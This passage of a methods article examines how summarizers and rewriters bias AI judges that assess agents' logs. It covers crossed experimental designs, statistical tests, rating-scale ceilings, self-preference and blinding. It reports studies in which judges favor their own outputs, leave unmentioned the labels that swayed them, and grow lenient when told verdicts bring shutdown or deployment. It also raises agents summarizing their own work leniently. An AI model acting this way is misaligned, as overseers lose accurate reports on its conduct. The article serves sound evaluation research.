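| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 (37.5%) | 8 (33.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 (50.0%) | 12 (50.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 (54.2%) | 8 (33.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 (33.3%) | 10 (41.7%) |

Gemini 3.0 Flash improved the most with summaries. It reported fewer problems overall, 105 instead of 114, so the improvement didn't come from guessing more. One instruction didn't make clear which of two kinds of analysis to use. No model pinpointed the ambiguity without summaries, but at least one did after reading which analysis the agent had chosen. With summaries, the five models together found 21 of the 24 problems, compared with 20 without.

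Opus 4.6 found five fewer problems even though it still had all the original material. If the drop is real, missing information can't explain it. The summary might have drawn the model's attention to the wrong part of the task, or the extra text might have distracted it. Part of the drop could also come from chance or from the table's scoring, which counts only exact matches. When Tu and colleagues also counted findings that identified the right area but not the exact problem, Opus's total fell from 19 to 18.

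The five models had 53 exact matches in total without summaries and 54 with them. On a different benchmark, the team added the agents' full programs instead of summaries, and four of the five auditors found more of the known problems, while the fifth found the same number. Full programs may have helped more because they contain more evidence, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that summarizing caused the weaker result.

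### When only the framing of a summary changes

The clearest test would give an AI judge two summaries from ordinary summarizers, with the same facts but different framing, and compare the verdicts. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. In *JANUS*, Giannouris and colleagues held the facts nearly constant, but people, not an AI judge, compared the overall impressions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers scored reworded texts, but these were full papers, not summaries, and the rewriters had slanted them on purpose.

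The nearest 2026 test, *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, used news headlines, which are very short summaries. It first rated the framing in 63,926 Chinese headlines on a five-level scale to find out what news outlets publish. In a second study, models from four independent developers judged matched versions of headlines. Changing the framing shifted their judgments of how misleading and how severe the headlines were.

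The shift in the "misleading" ratings isn't necessarily a mistake, because a sensational headline can be more misleading than a plain one about the same event. A shift in severity is harder to justify if the facts are the same. The headline versions were designed to differ in framing, so the experiment can't show how often an ordinary summarizer would add such a slant.

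## How to separate the rewriter's effect from the judge's

If a judge passes more agents when it reads summaries of their logs instead of the logs themselves, the summarizer may use lenient wording, or the judge may be unusually easy to sway. An experiment with one summarizer and one judge can't show which. The evaluator needs a *crossed design*, in which several rewriters process the same items and several judges each assess the originals and every rewrite. The evaluator can then compare rewriters under the same judge, and judges on the same rewriter's text.

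### Two quantities to measure

For each rewriter *r* and judge *j*, the evaluator calculates the average change in verdict on the same item:

*D*(*r*, *j*) = average of (*j*'s verdict on *r*'s version − *j*'s verdict on the source text)

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, a *D* of 0.03 means that rewriting raised the pass rate by 3 percentage points. A judge that is strict with every text is strict in both verdicts, so its strictness largely cancels out.

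The *rewriter effect* is the average of *D* across the judges. The *interaction* is the extra change for a particular pair of models, beyond what their separate averages predict:

interaction = *D*(*r*, *j*) − (average for *r*) − (average for *j*) + (overall average)

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of formula to study how language models treat people who combine two identities, such as a caste and a social class. Many audits instead report an interaction whenever a combination has a larger effect than either part alone. Suppose rewriting raises pass rates by 2 points overall, by 3 points for one rewriter and by 4 points for one judge. That pair should produce a rise of 5 points (3 + 4 − 2) even with no interaction between the two models, but the simpler rule would count it as an interaction because 5 is larger than both 3 and 4. When Rahul and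 colleagues applied this rule, with a standard significance test, to 150 artificial datasets that contained no interactions, it flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations.

Li and colleagues used a crossed design in their experiment on rewritten conference papers. The table shows how much the reviewers' scores changed when each of two rewriters toned the papers down, averaged over six style features under the standard reviewing prompt.

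| AI reviewer | Rewritten by GPT-5.5 | Rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −0.104 | −0.188 | −0.146 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | −0.058 | −0.151 | −0.105 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.074 | −0.106 | −0.090 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.012 | −0.001 | +0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.357 | −0.286 | −0.322 |
| Average | −0.116 | −0.146 | −0.131 |

For Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5's versions, the interaction is −0.357 + 0.116 + 0.322 − 0.131 = −0.05, and for Opus 4.8's versions it is +0.05. Sonnet may be slightly more lenient towards Opus because both are Anthropic models, but GPT-5.5 was not more lenient towards its own versions (−0.01). With only two rewriters, a judge's two interactions are always equal and opposite, so these figures can't show whether Sonnet rates Opus's style more favorably or GPT-5.5's less favorably. The differences between the judges' averages are much larger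 than these interactions.

The comparison works only if every version comes from the same items. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes an audit of AI hiring decisions in which the wording of the instructions seemed to change the effect of an applicant's race. When the paper restricted the analysis to applications that the two wordings shared, the estimates fell to −0.01 and −0.02, both indistinguishable from zero. The apparent effect of the wording came from differences in the mix of applications.

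### What tests of the judge alone miss

Testing a judge on specially written pairs of texts measures how strongly it responds to wording, but not how often a rewriter uses each wording, and the rewriter's effect depends on both. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all read the same summary, because its slant may be the only reason they agree. Detecting an interaction, where a rewriter's effect depends on which judge reads its output, takes at least two rewriters and two judges.

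Mistakes in an earlier step can also look like judge bias. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a study in which AI judges assessed true and made-up answers in Turkish and English. The judging and answer-writing steps shared a limit on output length, which cut one model's made-up answers to a few words. The results showed a statistically robust 32-point effect across the languages. Reading the truncated answers would have exposed the fault, but rerunning the judge would have reproduced the same effect.

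Many evaluators use a rewriter because the source text is too long for the judge, so the baseline is hard to get. They can run the experiment on their shortest logs or have people read a small sample of the originals. But short logs need less compression, so the results may understate the rewriter's effect on long ones. Comparing the rewriters only with one another takes less work, but this can't detect a shift they all share.

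### A worked example with 400 items

Suppose a judge reads 400 agents' logs, first as source text and then as summaries from one rewriter, and gives these verdicts:

| | Passes the summary | Fails the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the source text | 232 | 8 |
| Fails the source text | 20 | 140 |

Rewriting turns 20 fails into passes and 8 passes into fails, a net gain of 12 passes that raises the pass rate from 60% to 63%.

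*McNemar's test* shows whether chance could easily explain this gain. It ignores the 372 items with unchanged verdicts, because they carry no information about direction. If rewriting had no directional effect, each of the 28 changed items would be equally likely to go either way, and about 14 would become passes. The test statistic is

(20 − 8)² / (20 + 8) = 144 / 28 ≈ 5.1

If the rewriter had no effect, a statistic at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.02). The usual approximation gives a slightly low *p*-value when so few items change, and an exact calculation gives about 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the rewriter probably raises the pass rate, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

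Comparing each agent with itself removes the variation between good and bad agents, so the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points. An analyst who treated the two sets of verdicts as if they came from different agents would have missed the gain, because the standard error would be 3.4 points, larger than the gain itself.

Some of the 28 verdicts might have changed without any rewriting. Such random changes don't create a net gain on average, but they can make a small one harder to detect. Having the judge read every source text twice shows how many random changes to expect.

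The result also doesn't show whether the summaries made the verdicts less accurate. An expert can find out by reading the source text of only the 28 items whose verdicts changed. Exactly one of the two verdicts on each of these items is right, and the other 372 items don't affect the comparison because their verdicts stayed the same. If the expert agreed with the verdict based on the summary for 18 items and the one based on the source text for 10, the rewriter would have raised accuracy by 2 percentage points (8 / 400) as well as raising the pass rate.

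Testing more rewriters and judges makes it more likely that some result will look significant by chance. Three rewriters and five judges make 15 pairs. If the tests were independent and no rewriter had any effect, the chance of at least one result below *p* = 0.05 would be 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Evaluators can use a stricter threshold for each pair, or decide in advance which comparison matters most. McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent, so 400 excerpts from 20 agents' logs would provide less evidence than one excerpt from each of 400 agents' logs.

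### What more items and more rewriters can fix

Using more items makes the estimate more precise but does not remove a directional shift. With 4,000 items and the same rates of change, 200 fails would become passes and 80 passes would become fails. The gain would still be 3 points, but the confidence interval would shrink to about 2.2 to 3.8. If the changes had been random, the net gain would have moved towards zero as the number of items grew. A large evaluation can therefore produce a slanted pass rate with a narrow margin of error.

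Averaging the verdicts from several rewriters helps when they lean in different directions. If three rewriters change the pass rate by +4, −1 and −3 points, the average change is zero. If they change it by +4, +3 and +2, the average is still +3. For rewriters with a shared shift *s* and independent individual differences of variance *σ*², the average of *k* rewriters has

expected shift = *s*, variance = *σ*² / *k*

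Adding rewriters reduces only the second quantity. Models that edited posts on contested topics often leaned the same way, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that *s* is zero. Panels of judges have a similar weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that repeatedly sampling judges adds little when their errors are correlated.

### Pass rates and rankings

A *uniform shift* changes every system's result by the same amount. Suppose agents A and B pass 62% and 60% of their tasks when the judge reads the source text. If the rewriter adds 3 points to both, A still leads, but both agents now clear a required pass rate of 63%, which neither reached before. If the rewriter adds 3 points only to B, then B overtakes A. To tell the two situations apart, the evaluator subtracts one agent's change from the other's:

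(A after rewriting − A before) − (B after rewriting − B before)

The result is 0 for the uniform shift and −3 points for the shift that favors B.

Mohtadi and colleagues found that when GPT-4o read summaries, its grades shifted but the rankings of search systems stayed fairly stable. Differences between judges can also shift scores with little effect on rankings. In an audit of AI essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that judges differed greatly in strictness, but adjusting for this changed the rankings no more than chance could explain. The judges' correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores the average level of the scores, so an evaluator who checked only correlation would have missed the differences in strictness, which were the largest effect in the study. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026)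 describes a similar pattern for models that may have seen the test questions during training.

Rankings can change with the judge, however. *ProactBench* (2026) had judges from different model families score the same conversations from seven models using the same rubrics. GPT-5.5 came first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first with both judges from other families. Only the judge changed, so the judges must have responded differently to particular systems.

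Using different rewriters for different systems' texts may also favor some systems. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had seven language models produce new versions and then act as judges. Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

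A model that prefers its own résumé to a human-written one might prefer any AI-written résumé, which would be a rewriter effect and not an interaction between judge and rewriter. Comparing AI versions with one another helps distinguish the two. DeepSeek-V3's measured preference for its own version was 69% against Llama 3.3 70B's and 28% against GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference for their own versions over other models'. Self-preference varies from pair to pair, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

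The same problem could arise when agents summarize their own work for a judge. Each agent would then have a different rewriter, and an agent that summarizes its work leniently could be mistaken for one that behaves well. Using one outside rewriter for every log removes this confusion, though that rewriter may still describe some agents' logs more favorably than others.

An interaction can also be too small to establish. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same conference papers. The AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.340 points higher than the human reviews did, and other papers 0.244 points higher. Most of the higher scoring therefore applied to both kinds of paper. The difference of 0.096 is the extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers, but the evidence for it is weak (*p* = 0.058).

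### Bias from writing a test and bias from grading it

In a related setting, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich separated an earlier model's influence from the grader's. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), they studied translation tests in which a model wrote the texts to translate, graded the translations, or did both. The three models they tested were also the translators, so each could favor itself.

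When a model only wrote the texts, an independent translation metric did the grading. When it only graded, the texts came from an existing human-written collection. The team then compared the rank a model gave itself, from 1 (best) to 3, with the ranks it got when the other two models did the same job:

self-bias = (model's rank in its own test) − (its average rank in the other models' tests)

A negative number means the model ranked itself better than the others did. The table shows averages for translations into English from less widely used languages such as Bemba and Aymara.

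| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Did both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models were more biased when they both wrote and graded the texts than when they only wrote them, and each ranked itself first. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Their figures support this most clearly for Claude, whose combined bias is larger than the sum of its separate biases (−0.39). Gemini and GPT-4.1 were less biased when they did both than when they only graded, so most of their combined bias may come from grading.

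This comparison is rough because the grading test used different texts. The ranking scale may also hide some compounding, because no rank can be better than 1 and the models already gave themselves average ranks between 1.12 and 1.22 when they did both jobs.

The bias from writing texts seems to come partly from repetition. A model that isn't fluent in a language tends to repeat its own phrases, which it can translate more easily than its competitors can. In the two languages the team examined, 22.3% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive. Choosing the 50 most varied texts from each set of 200, instead of the 50 least varied, reduced GPT-4.1's writing bias from −0.296 to −0.195. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was at most 0.15 in either direction.

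### Writing new items and rewriting given ones

A model that writes a test chooses its topics and often its answers too, whereas a rewriter starts with material that already exists. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured how much this matters. They define a generator's bias by comparing its accuracy with the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

bias = (accuracy / reference average) on its own test − (accuracy / reference average) on a human-made test

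Dividing each score by the reference average on the same test adjusts for differences in difficulty between the tests. For example, if a model scores 60% on its own test and 55% on the human one, and the reference average is 50% on both, its bias is 60/50 − 55/50 = 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1.

To measure the effect of style, the team had each model paraphrase human-written questions, kept the human answers, and tested the model on its paraphrases. They measured the effect of wrong answers separately by keeping the human questions and having the model write the answer key. If a model makes the same mistake in the key and on the test, its wrong answer is marked correct.

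| Source of bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own paraphrases | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Model's own choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Model's own answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Entire test written by the model | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Paraphrasing had the smallest effect in both subjects. In mathematics, it would raise a model's score by about one percentage point if the reference average were 50%. The three parts add up to more than the bias of a complete test, so they overlap. The exact share due to style depends on how one divides that overlap.

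These results suggest that studies of models that write whole tests would overstate the effect of rewording an existing test. But the results come from exam questions with fixed answers. A rewriter may have more influence over an open-ended verdict on an agent's conduct, because the judge has no answer key and the wording can change how serious an action sounds.

Yuan and colleagues also had randomly chosen models paraphrase each other's questions, so that no test had a single model's style. This change, together with better answer keys, a broader choice of topics and a weighted combination of the tests, raised the average correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. Mixing styles can reduce the effect of one model's habits, but not of habits that all the models share. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues also suggest paraphrasing with a different model, but warn that this risks "introducing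 the rewriter's own biases".

One model can also influence another through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used those three models as judges. *Preference leakage* occurs when a judge favors a student because the student was trained on answers from a model related to the judge. Two models are related if they are the same model, if one descends from the other, or if they belong to the same family.

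The team measured leakage by comparing a student's win rate under its related judge with its win rate under an unrelated one. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. The related judge's 60% is 20% above the 50% average. The *preference leakage score* averages this percentage over the two students in a pair. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with one kind of student and 27.9% with another, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1% and 1.7%.

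The near-zero scores could mean that neither judge favored its own student, or that GPT-4o and Llama favor the same style and so both preferred the same student. The score can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the disagreement between judges. An evaluator who swaps one judge for another and gets the same result faces the same uncertainty and would need human verdicts or another outside standard to resolve it.

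### When a rating scale creates the effect

The limits of a rating scale can create an apparent bias. Suppose a judge would give a text 5 out of 5, and rewriting would raise or lower that score by one point with equal probability if the scale had no limits. Lowered scores become 4, but raised scores stay at 5 because the scale stops there. The average falls to 4.5, so the rewriter seems to lower scores even though its effect has no overall direction.

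The upper limit of a rating scale can also create a false interaction. If a summary makes a text sound one point better, a strict judge may raise its score from 3 to 4, while a lenient judge that already gave it the maximum of 5 can't go higher. The summary then seems to affect only the strict judge, although both judges responded to it in the same way. Likewise, a rewriter that makes every agent sound equally better will seem to favor weak agents, because the scores of strong ones can't rise.

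*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy emotional attachment, shows how results can change when a judge rarely gives the lowest score, 0. One judge gave ordinary control conversations an average score of 0.289, while a second judge, which rarely gave a 0, averaged 1.207. Every planned test subtracted the control score from the score for a conversation designed to provoke the behavior, so the second judge's higher baseline shrank or reversed many effects. For two Claude models, the effects were negative on all three dimensions. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

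Rounding can create a false interaction even when scores are away from the ends of the scale. If rewriting raises two judges' underlying scores by 0.2, one score may go from 3.4 to 3.6, which changes the reported score from 3 to 4, while the other goes from 3.0 to 3.2 and is still reported as 3. Rahul and colleagues tested this with artificial answers that contained no interactions. After they rounded the answers to a rating scale, their own method reported at least one false interaction in 20% of datasets, although they designed it for a 5% error rate. The other published methods they tested did so in at least 73%.

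Evaluators can check for a ceiling effect by separately analyzing items whose original scores aren't close to the maximum. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a study of how earlier scores influence AI judges, reports larger drops where the original scores were close to the maximum of 5, which a ceiling could produce. But scores further from the maximum also fell, by 0.23 points on average (95% interval 0.10 to 0.34), so a ceiling couldn't explain the whole effect.

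Another check is a Tobit model, which treats the highest score as "this high or higher". *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one to study how personalized AI scenarios affect people's attitudes to policy risks. In its second experiment, the scenarios increased the share of people at the top of the scale by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points. The Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones, which suggests that the ordinary averages understated the change.

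Pass rates have limits too, at 0% and 100%. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, warn that subtracting one change from another can be problematic for limited outcomes, and recommend logit models for binary ones. These models use the *log-odds* of a pass rate *p*, which have no upper or lower limit:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses log-odds to separate the effects of the item, the judge and the test condition. Suppose rewriting adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a pass for each of two judges. A judge with a pass rate of 50% moves to 62%, while one with a pass rate of 90% moves to 94%. The effect is equal on the log-odds scale, although the gains of 12 and 4 percentage points look like an interaction between the rewriting and the judge.

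The log-odds are more useful for comparing the judges' sensitivity. If the evaluation determines which agents a company may deploy, the percentage points still matter, because the first judge passes three times as many extra agents as the second.

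## Blinding the judge to who wrote the text

Evaluators often try to keep a judge fair by *blinding* it, which means withholding information that should not affect the verdict, such as who wrote the text. An evaluator can easily delete a label that gives this information, but blinding is harder when the writing style reveals the author. Blinding also leaves any framing in the text unchanged.

### What a label does to a verdict

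Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, attributed the same statements to different sources. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how much it agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

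Average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater when no source was named. When the label was "a person from China", agreement fell for all four models. It fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on politics and international relations. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, however, the label raised DeepSeek's agreement by 1.2 points.

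Deleting the label removes these effects, but disagreements about content remain. When no source was named, DeepSeek's average agreement with statements about Taiwan's sovereignty was 91.7% for its own and 56.3% for Grok 2's. Grok 2's statements favored independence, so the gap may come from the position they took and not from who wrote them.

A label can change a judge's scores even if it doesn't name a specific model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To keep writing style out of the experiment, they had each model choose 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored these selections from 1 to 7. The prompt attributed each selection to the judge ("your own selection") or to "another language model", whether or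 not this was true. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the real author made no detectable difference. Compared with their scores without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 mainly scored selections labeled "own" higher, while GPT-5.5 mainly scored those labeled "other" lower.

### Judges rarely mention the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could catch such effects by reading the judge's explanations. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, choosing the better text in each pair and giving a brief reason. The prompt also gave each text an invented label, such as 2025 or 1950 as the year it was written. The team then swapped the two labels and measured how much more often the judge chose the first text with one label than with the other.

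| Labels compared | Judge and texts | Shift towards the first label (points) | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3 235B, factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3 235B, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Human or language model | Gemma 3 27B, stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Human or language model | GPT-4o, stories | 16 | 0% |
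| Black or white author | Qwen3 235B, factual answers | −3 | 46% |

The judges' explanations were a poor guide to which labels affected their choices. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates that changed most of its choices between stories, while Qwen3 mentioned the authors' ethnicity in almost half of its explanations, though that label hardly affected its choices. Labels for the author's gender had small, inconsistent effects, and no judge mentioned them.

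The judges' silence is not strong evidence of concealment, because the prompt asked why the chosen text was better, not what influenced the choice. Some labels are also informative. A factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge has some reason to prefer a newer one. The same preference is harder to defend when comparing two stories.

### Earlier scores and stated consequences

A judge may also see what an earlier judge decided. In the main experiment of *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was random but always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores dropped the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The note also described the text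 as a revision, so the prior score may not explain the whole drop.

The same study has an example from a company that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 cases that an earlier classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. A second judge is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes, so showing it the first verdict makes it much less useful.

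Leaving the earlier score out is safer than telling the judge to ignore the note, because that instruction worked in one test and failed in another. On 219 cases that the classifier had got right, a wrong earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points, and an explicit warning reduced the average loss to zero. But when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the same warning didn't reduce the effect of the note, and step-by-step reasoning increased it from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

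Evaluators should also be careful about telling the judge what depends on its verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges assess 1,520 responses, most of which they had to label safe or unsafe. One prompt was neutral. Each of the other three added a sentence saying either that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The largest change was in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses unsafe with the neutral prompt but only 23.3% with the deployment prompt. The team had expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, although such a search can miss indirect references.

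The evidence that judges generally lean towards leniency is weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons were lenient, which would happen by chance with a probability below 0.001. That count includes comparisons with no change, such as refusals that the judge never called unsafe under any prompt. The comparisons also reuse the same responses and neutral verdicts, so they aren't independent. Still, the consequences of a verdict have no bearing on whether a response is harmful, so leaving them out of the judge's prompt loses no relevant information.

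Which information to withhold from a judge depends on the question. A judge deciding whether an agent was allowed to delete 40 files doesn't need to be told which company built the agent, how an earlier judge scored it or what will happen if the agent fails, but it does need to be told that nobody had asked for the deletions. A rewriter given a vague instruction to remove irrelevant context could remove that fact too.

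### Disguising the author's style

A judge that recognizes a model's writing can identify the author even after the name is removed. Mahbub and Feng tested whether disguising the writing helps, using multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and gave a reason. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's on questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and the team discarded verdicts that changed with the order. *Harmful self-preference* here means choosing one's own wrong answer over the other model's right one.

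The stronger judges overrated their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 beat the other models 73% of the time when it judged the answers itself, but 66% of the time when they were scored against the answer key. In a separate task, the judges had to identify which of the two answers they had written. Among the harmful cases, the correlation between identifying an answer as one's own and preferring it was 0.63. This is consistent with judges favoring writing they recognize, but a judge could also identify an answer as its own simply because it agrees with what the answer says.

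The lighter disguise, replacing two words with synonyms, made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Among four additional judges, the share of harmful cases judged correctly rose by 3 to 7 points.

The synonyms might have lowered the judges' preference simply by making the answers worse. To test this, Mahbub and Feng had models that had written neither answer judge the same pairs before and after the swap. These third-party judges changed their preferences much less than the judges whose own answers had been altered. The team also hired 30 people to compare the original and altered versions of 500 answers without knowing which was which, and found no difference in quality. The effect therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the judge is reading its own answer.

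Reduced recognition may not fully explain the improvement. Of the four additional judges, Mistral Small improved the most, from 26.8% to 33.5%, but it rarely recognized its own answers even before the swap. It identified them 8.3% of the time before and 7.1% afterwards.

The disguise can also turn some correct verdicts into wrong ones, because a judge that favors its own answers less may reject correct ones. Across all questions where only one answer was right, the synonym swap improved accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 2.8 points.

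### Why a thorough disguise backfired

Replacing two words can help, but both self-recognition and harmful self-preference rose when the judge paraphrased the other model's answer in its own style to remove all stylistic differences.

Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that once the styles match, the judge favors the answer it agrees with. A model that chose option B when answering the question will often still find B more convincing when judging. Eliminating this preference would require a judge whose verdicts don't depend on what it believes is correct, which is hardly possible when its job is to find the correct answer.

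To compare how much a judge is influenced by its own style and by its original choice, the team swapped the reasons. The judge wrote a reason for the other model's right option, and the other model wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the right option when it came with their own reasoning, so familiar writing could outweigh their original choice. The weaker judges became less accurate. But a strong model may also write a more persuasive reason than the other model, which would produce the same result even if the judge didn't recognize its own writing.

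The paraphrases themselves could be part of the problem. In the harmful cases, a model that had got the question wrong was rewriting a correct answer, and it might have weakened the argument. The checks with third-party judges and human readers covered only the synonym swaps, so they don't rule this out for the paraphrases.

### How much self-preference is real

Some self-preference is good judgment, because a strong model's answer is often the better one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from unjustified self-preference using mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. On mathematics questions where only one of two answers was right, Qwen 2.5 72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose that answer 86% of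 the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and always chooses its own answer on those. It also chooses its own answer on 4 of the 5 questions it got wrong. Then 95 of the 99 answers it chose from itself are correct, or 96%, but it has missed 80% of its own errors. This judge may be good enough for ranking models, but it shouldn't be relied on to catch its own mistakes.

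Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even the second kind of figure overstates the bias. A question that the judge got wrong is probably difficult for it, so it may judge any two answers to that question badly. They added a control in which another model's wrong answer takes the place of the judge's own, against the same right answer:

excess = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

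If the judge is merely unsure, the two probabilities should be about equal. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Chooses its own wrong answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | +6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
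| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons based on the methods of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. That excess was not negligible for large models: on factual questions, it was about 20 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, although each had given only 50 to 60 usable wrong answers.

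The first three rows repeat Mahbub and Feng's reading test. The excess disappeared for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but those were the two judges in which Mahbub and Feng had found little harmful self-preference. The excess remained for Llama 4 Scout. The repeat didn't test DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick as judges, so we don't know how much of their bias would remain.

The two teams also define self-preference differently. Suppose the judge and the other model in the control both wrongly chose option B. The judge will tend to agree with both answers, so the control subtracts that agreement along with the uncertainty. Mahbub and Feng would count a vote for B as self-preference caused by a shared belief, while Roytburg and colleagues would count it as an ordinary judging error. The verdict is wrong either way, but hiding the author can only help with errors that depend on authorship. To avoid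 the other errors, the evaluator needs a judge that can answer the question.

The experiment with story ingredients supports the more skeptical view. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. This reduced the estimated self-preference to 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. With those two judges included, the estimate was 0.18. But the selections contained none of the models' own prose, so this result can't rule out a preference for a familiar writing style.

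### A disguise is another rewrite

A model that rewrites a text to hide who wrote it is a preprocessing model, and it can introduce its own framing. Chae and colleagues repeated their labelling experiment with 90 research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style, using the prompt from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study of research ideas. The "own" label still raised the overall score, by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, so the rewriting did not remove the label's effect. All ten judges were also reading Claude's wording, which could have made tentative proposals sound more confident, as AI assistance did for hesitant writers in the British study.

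Even a two-word edit can change the framing, for example by replacing "deleted" with "cleared". To measure this with the third-party check, an evaluator can give the original and disguised texts to judges unrelated to either author. If their verdicts also change, the disguise has altered something besides the author's identity. If they don't, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the judges may all miss the same change.

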